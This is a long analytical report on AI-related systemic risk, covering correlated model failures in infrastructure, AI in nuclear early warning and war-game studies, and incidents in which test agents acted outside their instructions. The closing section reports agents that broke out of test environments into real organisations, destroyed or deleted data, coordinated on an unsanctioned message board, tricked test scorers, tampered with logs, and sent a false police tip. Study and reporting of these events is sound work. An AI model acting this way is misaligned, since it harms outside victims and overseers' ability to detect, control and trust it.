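The Epic model could have been wrong in hundreds of hospitals at once. Shared faults like this make simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose that ten utilities each have a 1% chance a year of losing control of their systems. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year, whether or not the faults are linked. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten utilities fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten use the same model and every failure comes from a fault in it, they fail together, and the chance is 1%, which is the maximum because all ten can't fail more often than any one of them does.

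Most real cases are in between. The middle column assumes that a tenth of each utility's risk comes from a shared fault that disables all ten utilities.

| Hypothetical figures | Independent faults | One-tenth of the risk is shared | All of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one utility fails in a year | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail in a year | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
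| Chance of ten years without any failure | 37% | 40% | 90% |

The 1 in 10²⁰ figure is too low, since one storm can hit several utilities. But even a small shared fault accounts for most of the chance of losing all ten. The last row is more troubling for anyone who judges safety by past failures. Ten utilities that share one model would probably go a decade without any failure, so they would look safer than ten independent ones until the year they all failed and couldn't borrow crews from one another.

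The best-measured precedent is the outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and emergency phone lines failed in several states. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff spent days repairing many of the machines by hand. The cause was an ordinary programming mistake. The update made the software read a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. A faulty update to a widely used AI model could spread in the same way, although modern AI did not cause this outage.

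Shared AI suppliers already fail fairly often. Ookla, which tracks outages, counted 51 days of major disruption at leading AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026). Claude accounted for 39 of those days, so the increase partly reflects problems at one supplier. In September, reports of trouble at ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok rose in the same minute, possibly because of a fault in shared cloud or network services. The coding tool Cursor also failed because it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic (insider.gr, *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini*). A company that buys from two AI suppliers may therefore still lose both to a single fault.

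### Outages in which AI tools played a part

AI tools have contributed to real outages, although the documented ones are small by national standards. The most closely reported outage occurred at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Amazon blames an engineer whose permissions were too broad, and says the outage affected one cost-reporting service in one region of China (The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). Both accounts can be true, since the agent could delete the system only with permissions that somebody had given it. Amazon has since required a second person to review changes to live systems.

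Amazon's retail site then had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out. A briefing note for engineers mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it was caused by an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not by faulty AI-written code. If the engineer got that information from the AI tool, the incident would be another case of automation bias.

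Agents can also do damage quickly. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases of agents causing damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from its count without knowing how many agents ran safely. There seems to be no documented case of modern AI causing a major failure of power, water or hospital care.

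AI might also cause outages indirectly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed November's run of failures to companies patching their software "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). His explanation is plausible because AI models have found thousands of software flaws, and rushed patches are risky.

But the two biggest cases don't fit this explanation well. L3Harris was working at the radio site because an old copper line was due to be discontinued, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Microsoft's defect did arrive in a software fix, but that was in July. It's also unclear whether outages were unusually frequent. Walker cites Ookla data showing the most problem reports of any week in a year, but only three major outages in 30 days, when five would be typical.

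### Data centres and the grid

AI also strains infrastructure that doesn't use it. Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that their share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. A developer can often build a data centre in two or three years, while a new transmission line may take ten. Until there are enough lines and power plants to meet the added demand, the grid has less spare capacity in a heatwave or a cold snap.

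A sudden loss of load is harder to plan for. A grid has to match supply and demand every second, so if a huge customer disconnects without warning, voltage and frequency rise. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds. Protective equipment at dozens of data centres switched them to backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, left the grid almost at once. Grid operators brought the voltage down and nobody lost power. This was another shared failure, because equipment belonging to many separate owners reacted in the same way.

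Many of those data centres did ordinary computing, so AI was only part of the cause. But AI is making data centres larger, and chips working in step to train a model can swing a site's demand within seconds. High voltage can cause blackouts. Investigators traced the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to a cascade of overvoltages, though data centres played no part in it. In 2024, no mandatory US reliability standard required data centres to stay connected through a brief fault. Such a requirement would be a fairly cheap fix if it applied before construction, when owners are still choosing equipment.

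AI systems that run in data centres also depend on the power grid. In October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres. A mistake in the control logic then kept the power off, and some services had problems for about six hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the outage affected banks, courts and hospitals. If a grid operator's forecasting model runs in a data centre, a blackout may cut off the model when the operator needs it.

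### What official guidance leaves voluntary

CISA and its partners give sensible advice on AI in industrial control. They tell operators to check whether they need AI, test it thoroughly, monitor it, build in failsafes and add it to their incident plans. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and that staff can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. But the agencies only "encourage" owners to follow this advice. Ignoring it breaks no rule, though a utility may have other legal duties to keep its service safe.

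The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes a testbed where utilities can upload a model and see how it behaves under attack. This is useful, but a model that resists tampering may still give a bad forecast in a record cold spell.

Finance has both advice and binding rules. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to have someone other than a model's developers test it, and to keep monitoring it in use. The regulators have since confirmed that such guidance does not have the force of law. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 but can't impose rules, warned that reliance on a few AI suppliers and similar models could make firms fail or trade in the same way at the same time.

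Most of the binding rules cover trading. Since the Flash Crash, US exchanges have had to pause trading in a stock whose price moves too far too fast, and brokers have had to check orders against preset limits before sending them. These rules apply equally to a person, a fixed program and an AI model, so regulators don't have to keep up with the technology. Power and water regulators could probably learn more from these trading rules than from more AI principles.

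### Does AI prevent more failures than it causes?

Many engineers would object, with good reason, that all of this ignores the failures AI prevents. A model that monitors thousands of sensors can detect a failing transformer weeks before a person would. Grid operators depend on forecasts of wind and heat, and Google DeepMind's GenCast model beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures in a 2024 comparison of weather forecasts. Even sepsis warnings can work. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different model at five hospitals and found that patients whose doctors confirmed its alert within three hours were about 19% less likely to die than similar patients whose doctors did not. That study was observational too, and the benefit depended on doctors acting on the alert.

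AI may also shorten outages. During the Exchange failure, Microsoft's engineers sent more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and struggled to keep track of what they had tried. Microsoft now plans to have AI agents help analyse data during a crisis, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*.

But fewer failures on average can still mean a higher risk of catastrophe. Suppose a shared model halves each of the ten utilities' yearly chance of failure, from 1% to 0.5%. The expected number of failures falls from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, but if all the remaining risk is shared, the yearly chance that all ten fail at once rises from negligible to 0.5%. The shared model is worthwhile only if ten simultaneous failures do less than twice the harm of ten separate ones. That is probably true for an office tool, but simultaneous failures of water or power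 could easily do much more harm because no neighbouring utility could help.

### What to demand before deployment

Planners can keep much of the benefit of AI if they insist on four checks before an operator relies on it.

The first is a manual fallback that staff have used. An operator should switch the AI off for a shift several times a year, including during a busy period, and record how long staff take to regain control and what mistakes they make. This is the only reliable way to find out whether staff have lost the skill to work without the AI. These tests cost money and reduce efficiency somewhat, so managers will be tempted to skip them unless a regulator asks for the results.

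The operator should also introduce the AI in stages. At first, the AI can make recommendations that nobody acts on, so that staff can compare them with their own decisions. It can then control one site before it controls twenty. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits what the system can change, requires human approval for some actions and keeps a way to undo them. Updates should also go out in stages, unlike CrowdStrike's faulty file, which went to everyone at once.

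Staged rollout doesn't always catch defects in time. Microsoft introduced its July change over several weeks, but the defect still went unnoticed for more than three months. By then, the company's normal tools couldn't quickly undo the change. Staged rollout can also delay urgent security fixes. A Microsoft executive now wants these fixes to reach every server worldwide within an hour of detection, which leaves little time to watch the first servers for trouble. Operators should probably reserve that speed for flaws that attackers are already using.

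Using different suppliers makes it less likely that all the utilities fail together. If five of the ten utilities used one model and five used another, with unrelated faults, the chance of losing all ten in a year would fall from 1% to 0.01%. But the chance of losing at least five would rise to about 2%, so neighbouring utilities should choose different suppliers so that one can help if the other fails. Regulators need to ask each supplier which underlying model, cloud service and data it uses, because two products with different names may share all three.

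Finally, the operator needs a shutdown procedure that it has tested on the real system. In 2012, faulty trading software at the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. While trying to stop it, staff removed the new code from the servers that were working properly, which increased the losses. A shutdown test should establish who has the authority to stop the AI, how long it takes, and what the pumps, ventilators or trading orders do in the first minute after it stops.

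## Assessing military escalation and nuclear false alarms

The faults that can black out a region or crash a market could also help turn a military crisis into a war. Commanders are as prone to automation bias as doctors, and weapons can react to one another as quickly as trading programs do. Unlike a blackout or a market crash, a nuclear launch can't be undone.

Public debate focuses on AI that could launch nuclear weapons without a human order. The closest real system is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to act before anything launched.

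AI that shapes what commanders see is a more immediate concern. Such a system might sort satellite images, estimate what an enemy intends or draft a list of options. The President would still decide, but based on what the software had selected. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it isn't clear what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or have too little time to do anything else.

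The use of AI hasn't gone very far inside the US nuclear forces. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But a conventional war can become a nuclear one, so AI in ordinary military headquarters can also affect the risk of nuclear war.

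### How a crisis could become a war

AI could leave leaders less time to decide. A missile can travel between continents in under 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast arrives much sooner. The political scientist Nathan Orlando thinks hypersonic weapons could leave three minutes for a decision, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian summary of his article in the journal *Survival*. If AI helps one side find and hit targets faster, the other side has to decide even sooner or risk losing its forces.

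Warnings can also be false or manipulated. In November 1979, US warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. AI makes convincing fakes much easier to produce. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets reported it as real. Someone who wanted two countries to fight could combine such fakes with false data in a sensor network.

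Autonomous systems might react to one another in ways that neither side intended. Suppose two rival navies send drone boats to patrol the same strait. One navy's boats follow any vessel that comes near, and the other's fire warning shots at any vessel that follows them. Every boat works as programmed, but the second navy's boats fire within minutes, and each headquarters sees only that the other side's boats behaved aggressively. In a 2020 RAND war game with human players, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. That was only one game, and there seems to be no documented case of such escalation starting a real battle.

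Finally, countries may fear that AI will expose their hidden nuclear forces. Submarines and mobile launchers discourage a first strike because an attacker can't expect to find them all. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US arms-control officials discuss whether future AI could make the oceans transparent enough to threaten missile submarines. If a country hides 20 launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the attacker has a 12% chance of finding them all. If the chance of finding each launcher rises to 99%, the chance of finding all 20 rises to 82%.

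The fear could be dangerous even if the technology never works that well. A country that expects to lose its weapons may let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning, and both make a mistaken launch more likely. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the success of AI-assisted intelligence in the 2026 war against Iran may also tempt American commanders to strike an enemy's nuclear forces first.

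### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, when it reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

Petrov had been instructed to pass the warning up the chain of command. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he waited for other evidence of an attack. None arrived. Oko had registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles.

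Orlando believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed on the warning. That is hard to know, because they could have noticed the lack of other evidence as well. But Petrov understood how a country would be likely to start a nuclear war, which wasn't in the satellite data. A machine that only followed his instructions would have forwarded the alarm.

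The Petrov case is weaker evidence than it may seem that human judgement is a reliable safeguard. Petrov disobeyed orders, and he later said it was lucky that he was the one on shift. Planners can't rely on every duty officer to do the same.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Petrov's doubts also made statistical sense, because false alarms can easily outnumber real attacks even with a very good warning system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000.

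Over a million days, there would be about 10 attacks, and the system would detect 9.9 of them and give about 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 100), or about 9%. The table shows how this changes with different assumptions.

| Invented case | Real alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
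| Detects 99.9% of attacks | 9.99 | 100 | 9% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Original system in a crisis, with attack 100 times as likely | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| Same crisis, with ten times as many false alarms | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold helps a lot more here than better detection, which barely helps. The result also depends heavily on the chance of an attack, which no sensor can measure. An alarm that is probably false in peacetime is probably real in a severe crisis, unless the crisis also produces more false alarms. It might well, because both sides would be moving forces, jamming each other's sensors and perhaps testing missiles.

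A second sensor is very valuable if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If a radar with the same error rates also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9% to 99.9%. But if the same AI model interprets the data from both sensors, and one in ten false alarms appears on both as a result, the chance that an alarm on both is real is only about 50%.

Fewer false alarms can also make people trust the system more. In the original example, a false alarm occurs about once every 27 years, and the tenfold improvement reduces that to once every 274 years. If leaders would have launched in response to 1% of false alarms before the improvement but 20% after it, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch would double.

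### Can better information calm a crisis?

The tenfold reduction is the best argument for using AI in early warning, and a serious one. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI might achieve it. Software can use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, a capability Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It can also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, and spot odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

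AI could help reassure leaders during a false alarm. If it can quickly confirm that the other side's bombers are on the ground and its submarines are in port, a single radar warning will look less convincing. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide. If AI cuts the time needed to assess a warning from eight minutes to three, the President gains five minutes to call the other side or wait for a second sensor, but that benefit is lost if commanders use the time to launch sooner. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* warns that without clear guidance, the United States might miss useful applications of AI or adopt it in ways that undermine deterrence.

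The worst false alarms tend to come from conditions nobody expected, for which a model has little or no training data. Orlando writes that in October 1960, a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty after detecting the Moon rising over Norway. A model can learn from thousands of test launches, but it has no data from a large nuclear missile attack because one has never happened.

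Agahi also points out that operators can detect a launch without knowing what it means. In January 1995, Russian radar operators correctly detected a rocket off Norway, and Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. More accurate tracking wouldn't have prevented the alert, but software that matched the track to the notice might have.

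In February 2026, a US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about AI assessments that nobody checks properly. US forces used AI to find targets in that war, but that alone doesn't show that AI caused the mistake. AI that filters out false tracks and checks sensors seems worth having, as long as its users can see the raw data. AI that estimates an enemy's intentions is much harder to test, and a wrong estimate could do more harm.

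### Language models in nuclear war games

Since 2024, researchers have placed language models in simulated crises. Officers could use these models to draft their options, though nobody is proposing to let one order a nuclear strike.

In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, AI models made decisions for fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis, in which nuclear weapons were not an option, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

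In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Its options ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

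Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A model deliberately chose full-scale nuclear war only once, while accidents caused it twice. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, but that figure includes alerts and threats, so it isn't a rate of nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

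Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This fits the worry about decision time, but Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got very different numbers in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to choose from a short list of responses to 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use the weapons in less than 2%.

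Both experiments included GPT-5.2, so the choice of model can't explain the whole difference. A game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns would do so at least once in 28% of games that long. The rest of the difference probably comes from the experiments' design, since Payne's models faced opponents that were also escalating.

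These results may not predict what would happen in real use, for several reasons:

- The rules can reward escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one side has nuclear weapons, and it wins the game by launching them.
- Models respond to the framing. Several models in that study refused a direct question about a nuclear strike but answered when it was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues add that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.
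- Fixed choices leave out much of diplomacy. The models in the benchmark couldn't ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message.
- Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people complete the same task, so their results don't show whether the models were more warlike than human advisers.
- A military system would have its own instructions, data and tools, and probably a newer model.

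The most useful finding for planners is that the models' answers were inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If two officers each asked the same question once, a nuclear threat might therefore appear at the top of the list for only one of them.

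### US policy on nuclear and autonomous weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment to human control.

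In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. The statement doesn't define human control, provide a means of verification, or mention early warning. Either government could comply with it while relying on AI for all the information its leader sees before deciding.

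In June 2026, President Trump changed US policy on military AI by issuing a national security memorandum that replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The earlier guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. Its repeal doesn't authorise AI to launch nuclear weapons, but planners should check which binding rule now keeps a human in those decisions. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, nonetheless sees the administration's June directives as more cautious about AI than its earlier approach.

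The rules for other weapons are looser. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. It also requires realistic testing, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year.

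The Pentagon is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes an April 2026 targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The doctrine and the official's statement can both be true, since the doctrine is about the future. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a December memo set near-term deadlines for organising it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

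Existing nuclear commitments mostly cover who makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and give much less attention to the quality of the information behind it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent checks for ways that weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. For AI systems close to nuclear decisions, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, logs of what the AI did, and tests of how people work with it. One such test would give a headquarters a convincing false warning during an exercise and record whether anyone questions it before time runs out.

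## Assessing AI agents that act outside their instructions

An AI agent can cause trouble by doing something nobody asked it to do, even if nobody intends an attack or acts on a false alarm. In 2026, companies disclosed that agents being tested had broken into other organisations, filed forms on a State Department website and sent a police force a made-up tip about a murder. None of these events came close to a catastrophe, so planners have to judge whether they are warnings of one.

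### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published guidance on "super intelligence control incidents", using the government's new term for AI. According to National Law Review, these are incidents in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge of it. The limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator did not foresee and ban it. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident can occur without harming anyone outside the company.

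A control incident is one that an AI system causes, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident the system may be the target, for example when hackers steal its data. An event can be both if an agent breaks into someone else's computers. But some of the agencies' examples of control incidents involve no hacking, such as an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or spends money without permission.

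The agencies also define a control near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. An agent that finds the password to its operator's payroll system but never uses it might qualify.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor a hostile outsider directed it. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if the agent was following commands that somebody hid in a web page, or if somebody tampered with the model to make it misbehave when triggered. This makes sense because the remedies differ. After a manipulation, investigators look for the manipulator and block the access they used. After an uninstructed action, or control incident, the developer has to find out why the agent acted as it did and whether other copies would do the same. The risk of manipulation also depends partly on how many people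 want to attack, while control incidents can become more common simply because more agents are running.

The distinction is harder to apply while an event is under way. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays a sponsored article by a specialist at the security company BeyondTrust, who argues that responders can see which account acted and what it did, but usually not why. It seems sensible to respond to both kinds of event the same way at first and classify them afterwards.

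### The incidents of 2026

The largest known incident began with an OpenAI test of hacking ability. In July, agents that should have had no internet access broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

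METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. METR estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents spent much of their effort tricking the software that scored the test, and some of it tampering with logs.

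Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company that day without knowing that its own agents were responsible, and made the connection only on 20 July, according to Willison's timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had already seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed.

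OpenAI's agents also breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's health and welfare payments, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The agents had unintended contact with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

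After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had ended in break-ins at three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used what it obtained from one of them to get further into a security company's network. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

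In a later assessment, Anthropic adds that Opus 4.7 deleted records. The assessment also includes a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which the first search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

It did find many smaller cases. A Claude model meant to fill in a practice version of a government form submitted 20 US visa applications on the real website. All were incomplete, so the State Department didn't process them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, told Philadelphia police that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description near a murder scene. A spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it.

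In July, Britain's AISI ran a hacking exercise in which it deliberately gave AI agents access to the live internet. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

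Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. In a TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts from the four companies between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He writes that there were probably over 80 individual actions or events, but he doesn't list them, so the number is hard to check.

Many of the delays were long:

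| Incident | Delay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | About a week after the attack ended before OpenAI made the connection |
| OpenAI agents in the Medicare portal | 84 days from breach to notification |
| Google's Gemini in three companies | About four months from breach to confirmation |
| Claude in three organisations | Roughly three to four months to detect the earliest case |
| Claude's January break-in | At least six months to detection |
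| False police tip | 72 days to detection, 81 to notification |
| Visa forms | About two months or about fourteen for most of them, depending on the account |

The last row is uncertain because PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the forms to August 2025, while Hoefer's account implies August 2026. AISI published its findings much faster, in about five weeks at most.

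Victims often can't make up for a developer's delay in warning them. When Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations it had identified in July, the two it reached had not noticed anything. TechRadar notes that companies typically keep their logs for 90 days, so a warning four months later may come after the evidence is gone.

### How far these events were from a catastrophe

On the CNAS scale, which ranks events by the response they demand, none of these incidents would count even as an emergency. No account of them describes a death or the loss of an essential service. The amount of damage is only a partial guide, though, because it also depended on what the agents happened to reach. It helps to ask how much control the operators had lost, which is a matter of degree:

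- The operator notices that an agent has broken a limit and stops it.
- The operator doesn't notice for days or months, but could stop the agent at any time.
- The operator knows and can't stop the agent quickly, because it runs on machines that belong to someone else or controls something that would be dangerous to switch off.
- Nobody can stop it. If this were permanent and the agent did enough harm, the risk would be existential.

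In most of the 2026 incidents, the operator could have stopped the agent but didn't know there was anything to stop. None seems to have involved an agent that kept running after its operator tried to shut it down.

An incident like these would probably become a catastrophe only if several things happened together. One is slow detection, which is already common. It matters more when the harm grows with time, as it would if an agent were steadily changing hospital records or gaining access to more networks.

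Many copies of an AI have also already acted together, at Hugging Face. Copies can fail in the same way even without communicating. In Anthropic's tests, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. Unlike in other shared failures, each faulty copy can take its own actions.

The public record contains no case of an AI agent reaching a physical system while acting outside its instructions, but an agent that breaks into networks could reach one by accident. A model that scans thousands of strangers' systems could come across an exposed controller like the one in Aliquippa.

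Persistence after shutdown is also missing, and would probably be the hardest to add, because a runaway agent would have to find enough computing power to keep running. The federal guidance singles out copying model files and running models where nobody monitors them. But the damage an agent causes can continue after it is shut down. The software that Mythos 5 published stayed online for about an hour, until the site's security systems removed it, and would have kept infecting computers even if Anthropic had stopped the model at once.

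An incident with all four features is much less likely than any of the events of 2026, but nobody has good enough data to say how much less likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the four features would give too low an estimate, because an agent that could survive a shutdown would probably also be good at avoiding detection.

### Faulty tests or a general tendency?

Anthropic has defended both explanations. In July, it called the break-ins by its models "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Irregular, an outside partner, built all the tests involved. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the test machines connected to the internet. The instructions stated that the models had no internet connection and were in a simulation, and did not specify which systems were off limits.

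The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still takes roughly this view, attributing the incidents to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four separate model failures. Good evidence supports this. Testers had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July break-ins. Clearer instructions might also have helped. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

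By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its mind. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company blames both poor operational security and two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

The evidence on Mythos 5 is the most worrying. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. If that false belief had been driving its behaviour, clearer evidence that the setting was real should have stopped it. Researchers tested this by rerunning the model from various points with edited evidence. Clearer evidence barely changed what the model did, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies given the same evidence without the history of the task were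 much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

The reruns of the unreleased research model were also discouraging, because it continued the attack in most of them. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that this model, its newest, had stopped by itself.

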